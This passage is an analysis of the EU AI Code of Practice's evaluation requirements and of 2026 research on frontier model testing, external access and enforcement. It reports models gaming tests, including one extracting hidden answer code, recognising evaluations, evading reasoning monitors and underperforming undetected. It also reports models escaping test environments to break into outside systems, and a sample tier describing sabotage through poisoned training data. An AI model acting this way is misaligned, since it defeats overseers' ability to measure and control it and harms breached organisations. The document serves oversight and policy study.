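The final Code gives industry much of the freedom it wanted to choose evaluation methods. It drops the quota of engineering hours and the third draft's instruction to make best efforts to test in all major European languages where relevant. It also no longer requires large providers to share evaluation tools, and only recognises the advantages of sharing them.

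Several other requests succeeded in part:

- **Credentials.** Microsoft wanted no formal qualifications for evaluation teams. The list survives, but no item on it is compulsory.
- **Repeat testing.** The model providers' joint paper asked for new evaluations only after material changes. The third draft dropped the six-month cycle, and the final text brings back a six-monthly report for a provider's most capable models. A provider can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use haven't changed.
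- **Early plans.** The third draft's separate forecasts and assessment plans for each model, due four weeks after notification, are gone. By the same deadline, a provider must still have a general safety framework in place, with estimates of when its models will reach higher risk tiers.
- **Access through an API.** A provider can use an API to give outside evaluators access after release. Before release they must have adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and a version with few safeguards.

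The chairs did not make outside testing optional, the request on which industry groups agreed most firmly. They also kept all four named risks on the compulsory list, although Hugging Face wanted to move three of them off it. The joint paper's signatories did not get what they wanted on publication. After release, a provider must not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings in line with its disclosure rules. Those rules can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Those who wanted stricter rules got compulsory outside testing, but the Code still includes the exception WITNESS had criticised, for similarly safe models.

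### Difficulties that remain

Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers to be measurable. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk, a provider can use other criteria, unless the risk is one of the four named ones. Those four include the three that Hugging Face thought nobody could yet assess to an accepted scientific standard.

Loss of control illustrates the problem. In the third draft, the chairs' sample tier for this risk described a model that sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and planting hidden weaknesses in their code. A provider can test for this in a simulation, but if the model recognises the simulation and behaves well, the provider learns little from the result about what the model would do elsewhere. The glossary gives this kind of behaviour as an example of deception.

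External validity is harder still. Appendix 3 requires providers to ensure it, but the glossary suggests showing it by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. A list of differences doesn't show how much they matter. In the uplift example, the provider could describe every way the harmless procedure differs from making a weapon and still not know whether the real gain was 5 points or 40. It can't check its estimate against real attacks because there are almost none.

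If the AI Office demanded proof of external validity, providers might be unable to supply it for the gravest risks. But accepting any careful description would reduce the duty mostly to paperwork. The Office could sensibly treat unproven external validity as a limitation of the assessment, since Measure 4.1 already requires the safety margin to cover such limitations. Providers would then have to be more cautious about release when they couldn't show that their tests predict real behaviour.

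### The chairs' plan for updates

The third draft had an appendix of recommendations on how to review the Code, which techUK (2025) took to acknowledge that the Code would need to evolve with the technology. The final Safety and Security Chapter has no such appendix. Its chairs and vice-chairs put their proposals in a separate statement to the Commission, which the Future of Life Institute published alongside the text. They recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with input from independent experts. These reviews would not necessarily take as much work as the original nine months of drafting. They also wanted a procedure for emergency updates that could take effect immediately, only in "very rare and exceptional cases".

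Two years is a long time in this field, and emergency updates raise a legal difficulty. The preamble to the third draft recognised that signatories would need to sign any update, but the chairs did not explain how an immediate change would bind a company that had signed only the old text.

Their third proposal, that the AI Office keep issuing guidance on how to comply as the field develops, avoids much of this difficulty. Signatories have already agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the AI Act. The Office could, for instance, advise that 20 people per group is too few for an uplift study, and providers would have to take that into account without signing anything new. But someone at the Office has to notice when methods improve. The chairs warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow the frontier of AI development, and asked the Commission to create a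 technical foresight unit and expand the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

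## What has been learned about evaluations since the Code

Microsoft had feared that tests would go out of date, and several leading ones did in the seventeen months after the Code came out. Researchers replaced some of them, as the chairs had hoped. Models also became better at recognising when they were being tested, which is harder to fix than an outdated test.

### Tests that wore out

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI coding when the Code appeared. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that it consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and it passes if its repair satisfies a set of automated checks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. Many of the checks it audited had rejected correct repairs, and models had seen some of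 the problems in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* concludes that higher scores increasingly reflected this exposure and no longer showed meaningful progress in real software work.

If the Code had named this benchmark, signatories would have had to keep running it after it stopped being informative, about seven months later. This supports Microsoft's warning about lock-in. It also supports the chairs' remedy, a state-of-the-art requirement, because that would not have kept the benchmark in use.

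METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a similar problem with its own best-known measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, runs the model six times on each, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

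p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR can estimate h only if its suite has enough tasks that the model fails. By January 2026, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), relatively few such tasks were left for the newest models. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

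By November it had harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025, and doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow about a hundredfold in the two years the chairs proposed between reviews of the Code.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single measurement. In November 2026 the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 10 hours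 might really be at about 4 or 23 hours. This matters for the Code because a risk tier depends on a model's level of capability rather than on the trend. If a company's next tier started at 20 hours, the company couldn't tell from a 10-hour measurement whether its model had reached that tier.

Cheating by models also makes evaluation results more uncertain. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that its time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, while counting them as successes could overstate it. This supports the companies' concern about legal uncertainty.

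AI can't yet design better tests by itself. In its November study, METR had models propose new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Models that recognise a test

*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when researchers were testing it. A year later, the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2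 Astra and Sol* (2026).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. Testers will see it misbehave about 6% of the time if it recognises 41% of tests, but only 0.5% of the time if it recognises 95%. At the lower rate, they could easily mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

Testers used to have a fairly good check for models underperforming on purpose. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing this (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*). The check works only if a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade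 monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being caught. This does not show that the model does so unprompted.

One of the best evaluation methods got worse because the models changed, which is a bigger problem for the chairs' approach than an outdated benchmark. If providers are required to use the best method, the standard rises only when that method improves. A provider could now do everything the state of the art allows and still be less sure of its results than METR was about GPT-5.

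The companies acknowledge this limit. In a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

### Can evaluations show that risk is acceptable?

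Anthropic's report is also the best available test of whether evaluations can support a decision like the one the Code requires before release. One of its main sections argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

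The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, and METR's figures suggest that this is happening fast. The Code doesn't require a provider to rule out all risk before release, so a judgement that risk is probably low could still be enough. But if the tests might miss a higher risk, the safety margin should be wide.

METR's review supports the objection's premise about the state of the science, but it also shows why outside assessment is worth having. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions.

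METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined whether AI was dangerously speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Even with this access, METR could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold that Anthropic itself had set, which is awkward for a Code that relies on measurable risk tiers.

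Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The public therefore has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, though the AI Office does not have to.

### What the new standards cover

Researchers and governments have started to fill some of the gaps that the Code left. In August 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposed a checklist for reporting test results, after consultation with 23 experts. Under the checklist, companies should state, among other things, which results would rule out a danger, which safeguards were active during the test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how well human experts did. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can show it to an independent third party that vouches for it. The first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological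 risks. It also assesses only the quality of the report, so a company could get full marks for describing a poor test well.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of the checklist's creators (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) then applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that for 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave some or all of the necessary detail. No report met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation.

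Missing details can change what a result means. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1, which suggested that the newer model was no better. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single right answer. The test's makers later recommended asking for every right answer, which is much harder. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden the improvement. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

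The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels:

- **Level 1.** Evaluators can query the model, including versions without safety training, and read its reasoning, but they can't see its inner workings. The paper regards this as current best practice and the minimum under the Code.
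- **Level 2.** They can also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities it assigns to its words. The paper regards this as the state of the art.
- **Level 3.** They get full access to the model's internal states and detailed information about its training data. No outside evaluator had yet tried this on a closed model.

The first two levels include at least 20 business days of testing, and the third includes more. A company can provide level 2 and parts of level 3 through an API, which would address much of the concern behind the "red line" in the joint position paper. The paper does not determine which level a particular model needs, and it relies on public information about what companies already provide.

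Governments have moved more slowly. The Center for Data Innovation had wanted the Code to adopt testing protocols from the international network of AI safety institutes. That network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* explains how to choose existing benchmarks, elicit a model's abilities, and check automated grading against human judgement. It does not cover red teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how models tend to behave, uplift studies or the interpretation of results. Waiting for these protocols would have delayed the Code by a year and provided advice on benchmarks, but not on the tests that matter most for the gravest risks.

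The network's document offers a partial answer to the conflict in Article 55 between standardised protocols and the state of the art. Under the network's approach, evaluators should always score answers in the same way but may vary the prompts and settings to find out the most a model can do. The AI Office could adopt this distinction in its own guidance without waiting for a review of the Code, which would come in July 2027 on the chairs' proposed schedule.

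### Outside testing in practice

Companies send their full Model Reports to the AI Office, so public documents aren't enough to determine whether a company complies with Appendix 3. They do suggest that outside testing often fell short of the appendix's standards at first. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after the duties had begun to apply. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but this is only a guide, so the shorter period was not necessarily a breach.

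Access has since improved in some cases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a version without its usual guardrails, which covers much of level 1. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. According to the Japanese journalist Akinai (2026), Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team in October 2026, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot assessment in early 2026 (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

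These arrangements show that companies can give outsiders deep access when they choose to, which weakens the argument that such access is impractical. They also support Microsoft's complaint that assessors are scarce, since METR was the assessor in so many of them. METR has published no time horizon for several recent models, partly because of limited capacity. It also provides technical assistance to the AI Office and has received free access to models from companies it assesses. With more evaluators, it would be easier to find one without such ties.

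### The first likely enforcement cases

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which a year earlier had described loss of control as close to science fiction. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

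In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

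Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers doubt the Act applies at all, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it would also help a company much less if its model was already on sale.

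If the lawyers are right, the law would require companies to run demanding tests before release but give regulators little control over how safely they run them. That gap would be serious because a realistic test of a model's hacking ability can itself cause harm. Even if the Commission wins, the cases may be decided on how the companies contained their models, without settling what counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation.
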